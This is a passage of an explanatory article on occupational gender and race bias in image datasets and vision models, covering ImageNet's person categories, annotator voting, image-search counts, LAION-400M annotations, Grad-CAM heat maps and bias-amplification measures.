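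The flaw is clearest in family roles. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although Yang and colleagues note that being female is the only thing that could identify either in a picture. They suspect that workers who had a daughter or sister found the words easy to picture. "Mother" scored 4.3, and its pictures mostly showed women holding children. A classifier trained on them would probably learn to label any woman holding a child a mother, including a nanny or a paediatric nurse.

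Familiarity also affected the scores. "Peasant" received 3.36, while "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, received 1.70. Rare occupations may therefore have failed because the workers didn't know the words. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage, since workers are also more likely to mislabel pictures for words they don't know.

The researchers tested whether a classifier labels imageable categories more accurately than others. They trained a ResNet-34, a neural network design from 2015, on 143 safe categories with 1,000 pictures each. It correctly labelled 63.8% of test pictures in the imageable categories and 53.0% in the others. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23, so differences in imageability account for only about 5% of the differences in accuracy (0.23 squared is about 0.05).

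Individual categories help to explain why the relationship is so weak:

| Category | Imageability | Accuracy | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% | The pictures look alike |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% | A second category had almost the same meaning |
| Ancient (a person of ancient times) | 2.5 | 89% | Many pictures showed artefacts, not people |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% | The pictures had little in common |

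The 53.0% is arguably the more worrying figure. Random guessing among 143 categories would be right less than 1% of the time, so the network had learned something about labels that people find hard to picture. The "ancient" category suggests that the network may have learned the narrow kind of picture that search engines and workers settle on for a label, which a classifier can recognise without recognising the people the label describes. High accuracy on an occupation could likewise mean either that the occupation is visible or that its pictures are stereotyped.

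Luccioni and Crawford object to the whole approach. They argue that psychologists developed imageability for a different purpose, and that someone who looks at a picture of a person hanging up laundry has no grounds for the label "washerwoman". Crawford also co-wrote *Excavating AI*, so the new paper is not an independent critique, but it does examine the cleaned version of ImageNet released in 2021. The category "legal representative" had survived, and every picture in it showed a man in a business suit. Luccioni and Crawford also found 25,593 pictures from deleted categories that remained under other labels. Some of the new labels were harmless, such as "singer" for "songstress", but others were not, such as "G-string" for "cover girl".

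The cleaned list has also had little influence on the classifiers that people use. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular public library that had been trained on the large version of ImageNet. Twenty came out after the cleaned version, but only one of these, MViTv2 (2022), had used it. Seven of the other 19 were versions of EVA-02 (2023), the family that scored 90% in the comparison by Kisel and colleagues, and all seven had been trained on the 2011 list. Developers often retrain such models on the usual 1,000 labels, so "snob" is no longer a possible answer, but the pictures that workers once filed under it still affect the network's internal numbers.

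### Counting only those who look the part

Yang and colleagues also examined who appeared in the remaining pictures. They took 100 pictures from each of the 139 remaining categories that had at least 100, for a total of 13,900, and asked crowd workers to record perceived gender presentation, skin colour and age. At least two workers judged each picture, and the researchers added more until enough of them agreed, though two were enough for about 71% of the pictures.

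Men outnumbered women overall, although some categories were mostly female. On average, only 6.2% of the pictures in a category were labelled "dark" for skin colour. Categories with much higher shares largely followed stereotypes, such as rappers (66.4%) and basketball players (34.5%). "First lady" reached 51.9% because most of its pictures showed Michelle Obama. Workers could also answer "unsure" about gender, but they seldom did except for newborn babies and for scuba divers, whose masks and suits hide much of their appearance.

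These figures could overstate how closely an occupation's pictures match its stereotype, because the task asked workers to record gender, skin colour and age only for people who looked to them like members of the category. If a picture showed two nurses, a woman and a man, and the worker thought only the woman looked like a nurse, the man would not be counted.

### Physicians whom people take for nurses

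Such judgements can be checked in hospitals, because the staff know their own jobs. In the photograph surveys described earlier, scrubs led many people to take a woman physician for a nurse. A white coat helps people recognise a physician of either gender, but it does not narrow the gap between men and women. When the man and woman pictured in *Public Perceptions of Physician Attire and Professionalism in the US* wore white coats over business clothes, 88.3% of respondents took the man for a physician and 71.7% took the woman for one. Respondents were about five times as likely to take the woman for a physician assistant as they were the man.

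The mistakes are common at work too. Foote, Jain and colleagues surveyed 161 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) at two Boston hospitals for *Association of Perceived Role Misidentification With Use of Role Identity Badges* (2022). Among the women, 79% said somebody mistook their role at least once a week, compared with 24% of the men. The exact figures could be off because they are self-reported and fewer than half of the eligible residents completed both of the study's surveys, but faulty memory alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

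When protective clothing hides other cues, people can rely almost entirely on gender to tell doctors from nurses. *Gender Bias and the Lack of Equity in Pandemic Nursing in China* reports interviews with nurses who treated Covid patients on wards where everyone wore the same protective suits. The nurses said patients worked out who was a man or a woman from height and voice, and used that to decide whether to say "doctor" or "nurse". This is the same gender rule as in the scrubs example, though the interviews cannot show how many patients used it.

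Several hospitals have tried giving physicians a large badge that reads "Doctor". Olson, Dines and colleagues (2022), in *Physician Identification Badges*, surveyed residents in six departments at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota before and after an eight-week trial. The table gives the share of the 128 badge wearers who reported mistakes at least once a week:

| Who made the mistake | Before | After |
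|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50.8% | 10.2% |
| Team members who were not physicians | 35.9% | 8.6% |
| Other physicians | 18.0% | 3.9% |

The "before" column matters most for picture labels because colleagues in the same hospital misjudged residents' roles even though they could see much more than a photograph shows. An annotator who has never been inside that hospital should do worse. Mayo Clinic's *Role identifier badges can assist patients, reduce perceptions of bias* reports that mistakes were also related to race. Trainees from underrepresented backgrounds said people had asked whether they were janitors or had come to draw blood.

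The badges may deserve less credit than the Mayo figures suggest. In the Boston study, the share of residents reporting weekly mistakes fell by 18 percentage points among those who wore a new badge, but it also fell by 11 points among those who didn't. One resident thought staff read the badges but patients did not. Still, *"Doctor" Badge Promotes Accurate Role Identification and Reduces Gender-Based Aggressions* (Solomon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports improvements for women and none for men, as one would expect if onlookers had been using gender to fill in missing information.

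### What happens when onlookers vote

Image datasets usually combine several annotators' judgements. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but it can make the labels more lopsided if the annotators share a stereotype.

The survey by Goldstein and colleagues, in which 50.4% of patients took the woman physician in scrubs for a nurse and 39.8% the man, provides realistic numbers for an illustration. Suppose that annotators make the same mistakes at the same rates, independently of each other, and that a picture enters the "nurse" category if enough of them say yes:

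| Rule for accepting the picture | Woman physician accepted as a nurse | Man physician accepted as a nurse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator says yes | 50% | 40% | 1.3 |
| At least 3 of 5 say yes | 51% | 31% | 1.6 |
| At least 4 of 5 say yes | 19% | 9% | 2.3 |
| All 5 say yes | 3% | 1% | 3.3 |

Stricter rules keep out more wrong pictures, but a growing share of the mistakes that remain are pictures of women. By the same arithmetic, if a male nurse wears the same scrubs and looks no different from the man in the survey, a four-out-of-five rule would accept his picture only 9% of the time. ImageNet required more agreement for difficult categories as a safeguard, which could have removed a larger share of men than of women from the nurse category.

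Real annotation differs from this illustration in ways that could reduce or increase the bias. ImageNet's workers saw pictures that a search for "nurse" had already returned, so most may have shown nurses, and the search word may have made the workers more willing to agree. Whatever the exact percentages, when a picture doesn't make the job clear and annotators rely on gender, requiring more of them to agree favours people who fit the stereotype.

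Asking the people photographed could solve this, but adding more annotators would not. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a collection whose participants agreed to take part, were paid and supplied their own age and gender. Its makers could have asked participants for their occupations too.

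## Counts of who appears in pictures of each occupation

Researchers have counted who appears in the kinds of web pictures that models learn about occupations from. The earliest counts covered image search results, which also supplied the candidate pictures for ImageNet. More recent counts cover the huge collections of captioned pictures used to train contrastive models and image generators.

### Forty-five occupations on Google

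Most later counts follow the method that Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) used in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. In July 2013, they searched Google for 96 occupations, downloaded the top 100 pictures for each, and had three crowd workers record the gender of the people in every picture. They then compared the share of women in the pictures with US labour statistics.

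Kay and colleagues dropped more than half of the occupations. Searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and many results for "baker" were people with the surname Baker. Many of the firefighters were dark silhouettes, and the crowd workers could not agree on their gender. Hairdressers were dropped because most of the pictures also showed a client. Kay and colleagues considered asking the crowd workers which person was the hairdresser, but realised that the workers might use gender to decide. (The count of ImageNet by Yang and colleagues did rely on such a judgement.) Dropping these occupations avoids the problem but excludes jobs that people usually do alongside a client. The 45 remaining occupations had much the same gender mix as all 535 in the official statistics.

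Women were underrepresented in the pictures relative to their share of the workforce. For an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, the researchers estimated that about 45% of the pictures would show women. In their model, the odds of seeing a woman were 0.77 times the expected odds, which is equivalent to 43.5% of pictures, with a margin of error from about 39% to 48%.

They also found weaker evidence that search results exaggerate, making male-dominated jobs look even more male and female-dominated jobs even more female. A curve that allowed for exaggeration fitted the data better than one that did not, but the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. In male-dominated jobs, both patterns lower women's share of the results. For example, women were 27% of chief executives but only 11% of those in the search results, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a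 CEO?* (2015). In female-dominated jobs, the two patterns roughly cancel, so a search for a job like nursing should return about the right share of women.

Counting pictures of women does not measure how they are portrayed. Kay and colleagues noticed, for example, that pictures of female construction workers often showed models in sexualised costumes, who almost certainly did not work in construction. When crowd workers rated the top pictures of each gender, they found people of the job's majority gender more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. This could reflect the raters' own prejudice or real differences between the pictures, and the researchers could not tell which. If the pictures do differ, a classifier might be trained on many pictures of women labelled "construction worker" and still learn little about what real female construction workers look like.

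### Has search improved since 2013?

Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) repeated this count for 105 occupations, using a computer program to estimate the gender of people in over 10,000 pictures. Men made up 60% of the people in the pictures but 54% of the workers in those jobs. In 57% of the jobs, women's share of the pictures was below their share of the workforce. Pictures of women also tended to appear lower on the page.

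The Pew results do not show the exaggeration that Kay and colleagues reported. As HR Dive points out, at least 80% of the workers were of one gender in 38% of the jobs, but only 21% of the searches were that lopsided. The program's mistakes may account for some of this difference, because random errors make a collection look more balanced than it is. If the program misread one person in 20, a job that was 82% female would appear to be about 79% female and would no longer count as lopsided.

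Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, compared search results with the US workforce of 2020. They estimated that women made up 42% of people in the results for an occupation where they were 50% of workers, and concluded that little had improved since Kay and colleagues' earlier count. The 42% figure is well within the earlier study's margin of error, so the two studies are consistent with no change. Metaxa and colleagues also counted people of colour, who made up 16% of people in the results for an occupation where they were 22% of workers.

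Any such count captures one version of the search results. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, sent the same query to six search engines on the same day from 200 automated browsers. The 30 browsers that completed the search on Bing received 16 different pictures between them in the top ten places. Comparing two years is therefore risky if each year's figure comes from a single download. The choice of query also matters. *Perceptions in Pixels* notes that research on image search has mostly used queries the researchers picked, such as "doctor", which may not be what users type.

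### Nurses on Shutterstock and in The New York Times

Different websites show very different nurses. Singh, Chayko and colleagues (2020), in *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?*, used Bing to search four sites for pictures of four occupations in the summers of 2018 and 2019. Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, labelled the gender of the person nearest the centre of each picture. The table gives the share of women, averaged over the two years:

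| Where | Nurse | Librarian | Computer programmer | Civil engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 89.3% | 79.0% | 21.2% | 14.6% |
| Bing, all sites | 90.5% | 77.0% | 39.5% | 14.5% |
| Twitter | 83.0% | 69.5% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| The New York Times | 57.5% | 45.5% | 14.9% | 39.1% |
| Wikipedia | 71.0% | 24.5% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Shutterstock | 98.5% | 74.0% | 34.0% | 27.0% |

Bing's overall figure for nurses almost exactly matches the workforce share, which fits the pattern Kay and colleagues found for female-dominated jobs. In 2018, every nurse the search found on Shutterstock was a woman. Shutterstock sells stock photographs, which are usually staged to illustrate a topic. Buyers reuse these photographs across the web, so a skew on a site like this can spread to search results and training collections.

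Which site appears more biased can depend on the baseline. For nurses, The New York Times is the furthest of the four sites from the workforce share, at 32 points away, but the closest to equal shares, at 7.5 points away. Shutterstock is 9 points from the workforce share and 48.5 points from equal shares.

Singh and colleagues scored the sites on how far they moved from the workforce share towards equality, and concluded that sites where people select the content challenge stereotypes more than those that leave it to algorithms. The scoring is flawed because it also gives points for moving past equality. Wikipedia earned 54.5 points for librarians because 24.5% of its librarians were women, compared with 79% in the workforce, although 24.5% is nearly as far from half as 79% is. If a site gets credit only for coming closer to equality, Wikipedia's average falls from 12.2 points to about −0.5,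 below Twitter's 1.9, while the New York Times still leads with 18.6. The conclusion then rests mainly on one newspaper, with some support from Shutterstock's 5.2 points.

Some figures also changed a lot in a year. Women's share of Bing's pictures of computer programmers rose from 31% to 48%, while their share of the workforce stayed at about 21%. Women's share of the newspaper's pictures of civil engineers fell from 47.6% to 30.6%. Neither of those last two percentages is possible with exactly 100 pictures, so the searches must have returned fewer, and chance could explain much of the fall.

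To check Clarifai's accuracy, the researchers searched each site for "man" and "woman". The errors averaged 1.9%, but Clarifai did not label 9% of Wikipedia's results for "woman" as women. Some of Wikipedia's apparent shortage of women may therefore come from errors in the labelling or the search.

### Pictures, words and age

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) extended the count to about 3,500 social categories, which included roles such as "client" and "homeowner" as well as jobs. The study used over a million images from Google, Wikipedia and IMDb, and billions of words from the same sites. Both typically male and typically female categories leaned more strongly towards one gender in the images than in the text. Women were also more underrepresented in the images than in the text, public opinion or US census data.

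Part of the difference probably arises because a photograph of a nurse usually shows the nurse's gender, while text can leave it out. Removing gendered words from captions would therefore not stop a contrastive model from linking "nurse" with a gender. The size of the gap between images and text is less certain because it depends on how researchers put the two on the same scale.

The same team then studied age in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025). In nearly 1.4 million images and videos, women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles. The gap was widest in occupations with high status and pay. By contrast, the US Census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Walsh, writing for the University of California, reports that the researchers found the same tendency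 in nine large language models.

Counts of women and men in an occupation do not show whether the two groups differ in age. A collection of pictures could contain the right share of women physicians but show most of the women at 30 and most of the men at 50. A classifier trained on it would have few examples of older women physicians and might label them less reliably.

### What the pictures do to viewers

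Several of these studies also tested whether skewed pictures change what people believe. Kay and colleagues first asked people what share of workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people eight pictures of the occupation, with the gender balance altered, and asked again. The second answer followed this equation, with all the shares written as fractions:

$$\text{second estimate} = 0.074 + 0.803 \times \text{first estimate} + 0.070 \times \text{women's share of the pictures}$$

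If someone first guessed 30%, the equation predicts a new guess of 31.5% after eight pictures of men and 38.5% after eight pictures of women, so the most extreme change in the pictures moves the guess by only 7 percentage points. The skew that the researchers found, 45% instead of 50%, would move it by about a third of a point. Repeated exposure over years might have a larger effect, but the experiment measured only the answer people gave right after one viewing.

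People already had fairly accurate beliefs about these occupations, so the pictures had little to change. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, avoided this problem by using professions that few people know. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, they showed 395 people in three studies made-up screenshots of Google results and asked who was more likely to do the job. The screenshots matched the gender balance of search results in either more equal or less equal countries. People who saw the more balanced pictures were more willing to think of a woman in the job, and *Gender bias in search algorithms has effect on users, new study finds* (2022) reports that they were also more likely to choose a woman as a candidate in hypothetical hiring decisions.

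Guilbeault and colleagues had people search on Google. In the 2024 experiment, those who searched for images of occupations ended up with stronger gender associations than those who searched for textual descriptions. In the 2025 experiment, searching for images strengthened people's beliefs about the ages of women and men in a job and affected whom they preferred to hire. Real searches are closer to everyday life than made-up screenshots, but the researchers had less control over which pictures people saw. Metaxa and colleagues found that both the pictures and people's own race and gender influenced whether they felt they would belong in an occupation.

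Viewers may also influence which pictures appear. Guilbeault told Stanford University (2024) that search engines adapt to what people click on, so clicks on female nurses make similar pictures more likely in later searches. When Kay and colleagues asked participants to choose one picture of an occupation for a business presentation, participants tended to pick someone of the occupation's majority gender. This tendency remained after the researchers accounted for how professional each picture looked. Together, these findings make a feedback loop plausible, but each covers only one step of it.

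### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

Search results are only a stand-in for training data, but the large training collections were too big to label by hand, so for years nobody could count the people in them. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues had human annotators label the people in a sample of web pictures, creating a dataset called Phase. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled all of LAION-400M automatically. This 2021 collection contains about 400 million captioned web pictures, and developers have used it to train open versions of CLIP.

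A detection program first drew a box around every person it found. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes. To label them by gender, the team had three vision-language models sort 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear", and kept 100,000 on which the models mostly agreed. They trained a smaller classifier on these and ran it on the whole collection.

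The classifier labelled 42% of the boxes as men and 35% as women. Excluding the mixed and unclear boxes, men make up about 55%. White people accounted for about 28% of all boxes, four times as many as the next largest group, but for more than half of the boxes the classifier could not assign a race or ethnicity.

The classifier was right 97.2% of the time on test pictures, but the models already agreed on these pictures, so the pictures were easier than average. It matched the human labels 95% of the time on Phase and 90% on FACET. Girrbach and colleagues attribute most of the FACET gap to mistakes in FACET's labels.

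Two people also checked 648 of the labelled pictures. The classifier never confused a man with a woman in this sample, but when most of a person was hidden, it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the checkers answered "unclear". This is a particular problem for counting occupations. If a program labelled someone a woman because of a nurse's uniform, it would partly create the link between nurses and women that appeared in the count.

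In LAION-400M, 603,457 pictures with people in them have captions naming the United States, and 601,939 have captions naming India. Researchers usually compare web pictures with the US workforce because its statistics are detailed and easy to get. That baseline is hard to defend for a collection like this, and a difference from it does not by itself prove that the pictures misrepresent anyone.

The collection also links people to roles that are not occupations. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime words, such as "thief", "hacker" and "inmate". Men appeared with these words 57% more often than expected from their share of the whole collection, Black people 51% more often, and people the classifier labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often.

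### How well skewed data predict a skewed model

With the entire collection labelled, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether a model's associations follow its training data. They used 2,261 of the social categories from the 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, each of which appeared in at least 100 captions. For each category they found the captions containing the word, kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how strongly a CLIP model trained on the collection associated the category with each gender:

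$$\text{score} = \frac{a_F - a_M}{\sigma}$$

Here $a_F$ is the average cosine similarity between a word such as "nurse" and a set of pictures of women, and $a_M$ is the average for a set of pictures of men. Dividing by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the similarities across all the pictures, puts every word on the same scale. A positive score means the model associates the word more with women.

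The researchers fitted a straight line to the 2,261 points and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's scores that the line accounts for. It was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M itself, 0.64 with pictures from Phase, and 0.57 with artificial faces. Twelve CLIP models showed the same trends. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, image generators from 2022, the researchers compared the captions with the gender of people in generated pictures, and $R^2$ was 0.64 and 0.63, respectively. Both generators were trained on parts of a larger LAION collection, so the researchers used LAION-400M as a substitute for their actual training data.

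Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. The figure describes differences between categories, not the overall level of bias. If CLIP shifted every category towards men by the same amount, $R^2$ would not change. Something like this seems to happen, since categories that appeared about equally often with women and men in the data tended to lean male in CLIP. The figure also does not mean that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias. Establishing that would require training a model on different data.

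The overall figure is also an average over thousands of words. When the researchers repeated the test with 59 crime words and then 42 personality traits, the correlation was still positive, but the line fitted the data poorly. A handful of medical jobs would be an even smaller group, so the overall figure doesn't show how accurately the data predict CLIP's scores for "nurse" and "physician". The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions linked the categories with people who were not white.

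Girrbach and colleagues describe a comparison that also supports a link between data and bias. OpenAI's original CLIP showed more racial bias, while an open version of the same size, trained on LAION-400M, showed more gender bias. Both had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, so the difference probably comes from what was in the pictures rather than how many there were.

A model can also appear to exaggerate the gender skew in its training data when it does not. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the people in training pictures whose captions mentioned an occupation with the people Stable Diffusion generated for the same occupation. At first the model seemed to amplify the skew by 12.57% on average. But many captions indicated gender, while the prompts did not. When the researchers compared more similar captions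 and prompts, the amplification fell considerably.

The same mismatch can affect image classifiers. If caption writers tend to put "male nurse" under a picture of a man and simply "nurse" under a picture of a woman, a count of captions containing "nurse" would include both. But a user who asks CLIP to choose between "A photo of a nurse." and "A photo of a physician." is using "nurse" alone, which would have appeared mostly with pictures of women in training. The model could then associate the word with women more strongly than the count suggests, even if it had learned the captions perfectly.

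## How training teaches classifiers to use gender

Counting web pictures can show that a model's associations resemble its training data, but not how training produces them. To study that process, researchers have trained small classifiers on pictures with a known gender mix and examined what the classifiers learned. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used much smaller networks than today's models. They are still useful because a researcher can retrain a small network with one thing changed, which is very expensive to do with a model like CLIP.

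### Doctors and nurses from a search engine

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to label pictures as either "doctor" or "nurse". They started with VGG-16, a 2014 network that had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, and trained it further on the top 250 pictures for each label from a popular search engine. In these pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The classifier did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy was only 82% on a test set with a more even gender mix, where it labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

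On the 500 training pictures, a rule that labelled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right about 85% of the time. The same rule would be right half the time on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each job. If the actual test set was close to that balance, the classifier's score of 82% suggests that it relied on gender for a minority of pictures and used other evidence for the rest.

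The researchers then added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping the number per label the same. The retrained classifier scored 90%.

To see which parts of a picture each classifier relied on, they made heat maps in five steps:

1. The network processes the picture and produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps. In VGG-16 these are 14 by 14 cells. Each map has high values where the picture contains a certain pattern, perhaps long hair or a collar.
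2. For a chosen label, such as "nurse", the program calculates how much the label's score would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. This is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives that map a single weight for "nurse".
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero.
5. It enlarges the result and lays it over the picture.

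Steps 3 and 4 are, in symbols:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the score for "nurse", $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. Suppose a map for long hair has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 at the person's head, while a map for short sleeves has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 4 at the arms. The heat will then be 2.0 at the head and 0.4 at the arms.

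Both classifiers correctly labelled one picture of a nurse, but the heat map highlighted the face for the first classifier and the short sleeves for the retrained one. In another picture, the first classifier labelled a doctor "nurse", and its heat map highlighted the face and hair. The retrained classifier labelled the doctor correctly, and its heat map highlighted the white coat and stethoscope.

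Heat on a face does not prove that the classifier used gender, since a face also shows age, skin colour and expression. The maps can also be wrong about location. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out that the averaging in step 3 can hide places that the network used. For example, if a pattern raises the "nurse" score in one half of the picture and lowers it equally in the other, its average weight is zero and it disappears from the map. Selvaraju and colleagues checked their maps by covering patches of 2,510 other pictures and measuring how the scores changed. The rank correlation between the maps and the score changes was 0.25, better than for rival methods but still weak.

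The change in accuracy is stronger evidence than the heat maps because the researchers changed the training pictures and the errors fell. But the new pictures may have added more varied clothing as well as a better gender mix, and the paper reports overall accuracy for each classifier instead of recall for each gender.

A later paper on a doctor and nurse dataset, *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020), used heat maps to count predictions that relied on gendered features. Wrong predictions based on these features were much more common for the groups that the bias harmed. Counting only wrong predictions understated the problem, because a classifier can be right for a biased reason. For example, it might correctly label a woman a nurse, but only because of her hair.

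### Measuring amplification in imSitu

*Men Also Like Shopping*, the source of the earlier keyboard example, tested whether a model exaggerates the gender patterns in its training data. Its main experiment used imSitu, a collection of pictures, each labeled with a verb for the activity and nouns for the roles in it. A picture might be labeled "cooking", with a woman as the agent (the person doing it) and a spatula as the tool. The researchers kept the 212 verbs whose agent is usually a person, which left about 60,000 pictures. The verbs describe activities rather than occupations, although some, such as coaching and serving, are close to occupations.

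For each verb, they calculated a bias score, which is simply one gender's share of the agents:

$$b(\text{verb}, g) = \frac{c(\text{verb}, g)}{\sum_{g'} c(\text{verb}, g')}$$

Here $c(\text{verb}, g)$ is the number of pictures with that verb and an agent of gender $g$. Amplification is the score in the model's predictions minus the score in the training data, for whichever gender has more than half of the agents in training. Three of the paper's examples show the calculation:

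| Activity | Majority gender | Share in training | Share in predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Women | 67% | 84% | 17 points |
| Serving | Women | 59.8% | 87.8% | 28 points |
| Tuning | Men | 87.8% | 100% | 12.2 points |

The average for these three (17, 28 and 12.2 points) is about 19 points, but the researchers chose striking examples. The average over all 212 verbs was 5 points, and only 46% of the verbs showed any amplification. Amplification was stronger, at 7.2 points, for verbs in which one gender made up more than 70% of the agents.

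The researchers also tried correcting the predictions without changing the trained network. A program calculates the gender shares for each verb across the predictions for all the test pictures. If a share is more than 5 points from its training value, the program lowers the scores of the overrepresented combination, such as "cooking" with a woman as the agent, and predicts again. It repeats this up to 100 times. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose from 16% to 20%, still well below the 33% in the training data. On the test pictures, average amplification fell from 4.2 to 2.5 points, while accuracy fell only from 24.1% to 24.0%.

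This method makes the label for one picture depend on the other pictures in the batch. It also aims to reproduce the training data's gender shares, so if that data shows too few male cooks, the corrected labels would too, even if the correction worked perfectly.

### Two revisions of the measure

Wang and Russakovsky split amplification into the effect of gender on the label and the effect of the label on gender, as the keyboard example showed. They also found that the original measure can give the wrong answer when a collection contains many more men than women. An example of theirs, with occupations filled in, has 90 men and 30 women:

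| | Teachers | Other jobs | Labelled "teacher" by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Women in this collection are twice as likely as men to be teachers (67% against 33%), and the model exaggerates this difference by labelling every woman and no man a teacher. But men are 30 of the 50 teachers, so the original measure counts "teacher" as a male label. Men's share of teachers falls from 60% in the data to 0% in the predictions, so the measured amplification is −60 points, which looks like a great improvement.

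The revised measure compares each group's chance of getting the label with its chance of truly having it:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t}\big[\,y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\,\big], \qquad \Delta_{at} = P(\hat{T}_t \mid A_a) - P(T_t \mid A_a)$$

$A$ is the set of groups, $T$ is the set of labels, and a hat marks a prediction. $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and label occur together more often than chance, and 0 otherwise. In the example, women's rate rises by 33 points and men's falls by 33 points. Both changes strengthen the existing pattern, so the result is +33 points. To measure the label's effect on predicted gender, the formula swaps group and label, comparing $P(\hat{A}_a \mid T_t)$ with $P(A_a \mid T_t)$.

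The problem also occurs in real data. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that *Men Also Like Shopping* used alongside imSitu, has about 2.5 times as many pictures of men as of women. The original measure treated ovens as male because men appear in 56% of the oven pictures, even though men's share of the whole collection is 71%.

The 2017 model predicted "man" for 75.6% of COCO pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the confidence threshold to make the two figures match. This simpler fix cut amplification on the original measure from 4.0 points to 0.1, compared with 2.1 for the original paper's own correction. Most of the reported amplification in COCO therefore came from a general tendency to predict "man" too often. Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat the test on imSitu, so the amplification there could have a different explanation.

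They also trained each of their models five times and found that bias measures varied much more between runs than accuracy did, which is a reason for caution about any result from a single training run. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no error bars.

A second revision deals with combinations of labels, which a measure that checks one label at a time would miss. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) noticed that "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more with men in imSitu, but together they appear more with women. Men tend to unload packages outdoors, while women unload laundry or dishes indoors.

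One test of the idea used pictures of handwritten digits, divided into two artificial groups. Each of three corner pixels was white equally often in both groups, but certain pairs of them were not white together equally often. Two of the pairs occurred in one group 80% of the time, and in the trained network's predictions these shares rose to 92% and 99%. The older measures showed no amplification.

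The new measure ignores whether each change is up or down, so opposite changes can't cancel out. However, random fluctuations in rare combinations also add to the total, and a model that weakens a stereotype scores as badly as one that strengthens it. *DPA* (2024) proposes another directional measure, based on how well a second program can predict the label from the group or the group from the label.

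### Why balancing the pictures was not enough

An obvious way to keep a classifier from learning gender patterns is to train it on equal numbers of women and men for each label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) with ResNet-50, a network design from 2015. Their classifiers predicted activities or objects, not gender.

They measured bias by how easily a second network, called an attacker, could guess a person's gender from the labels alone. If plates appear more often in pictures of women, for example, the label "plate" is a clue. They trained one attacker on the true labels and another on the classifier's scores. Classifiers make mistakes, so for a fair comparison they also added random errors to the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the classifier. Amplification is how much better the attacker does with the classifier's scores than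 with these altered labels. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Training pictures | Number | Gender guessed from true labels | From true labels with random errors | From the classifier's scores | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
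| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |

After balancing, the labels contained almost no information about gender, but the classifiers' scores still contained a lot, and amplification hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were using unlabelled things in the pictures. For example, if children often appear in cooking pictures, a classifier may learn to associate children with cooking. Children also appear more often with women, so the classifier will then predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of women and men cook in the training pictures.

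Another of their tests supports this explanation. When they covered every person with a black box, the attacker could still guess gender correctly 63% of the time in imSitu and 64% in COCO, so the surroundings alone must have carried some information about gender.

The size of the amplification is less certain because the attacker received the true labels as yes-or-no answers but the classifier's predictions as detailed scores. Detailed scores can reveal more about gender even if the classifier's final answers are no more biased. This difference affects the original and balanced versions alike, so it does not explain why balancing failed to help. Balancing also meant discarding pictures, which made the classifiers less accurate.

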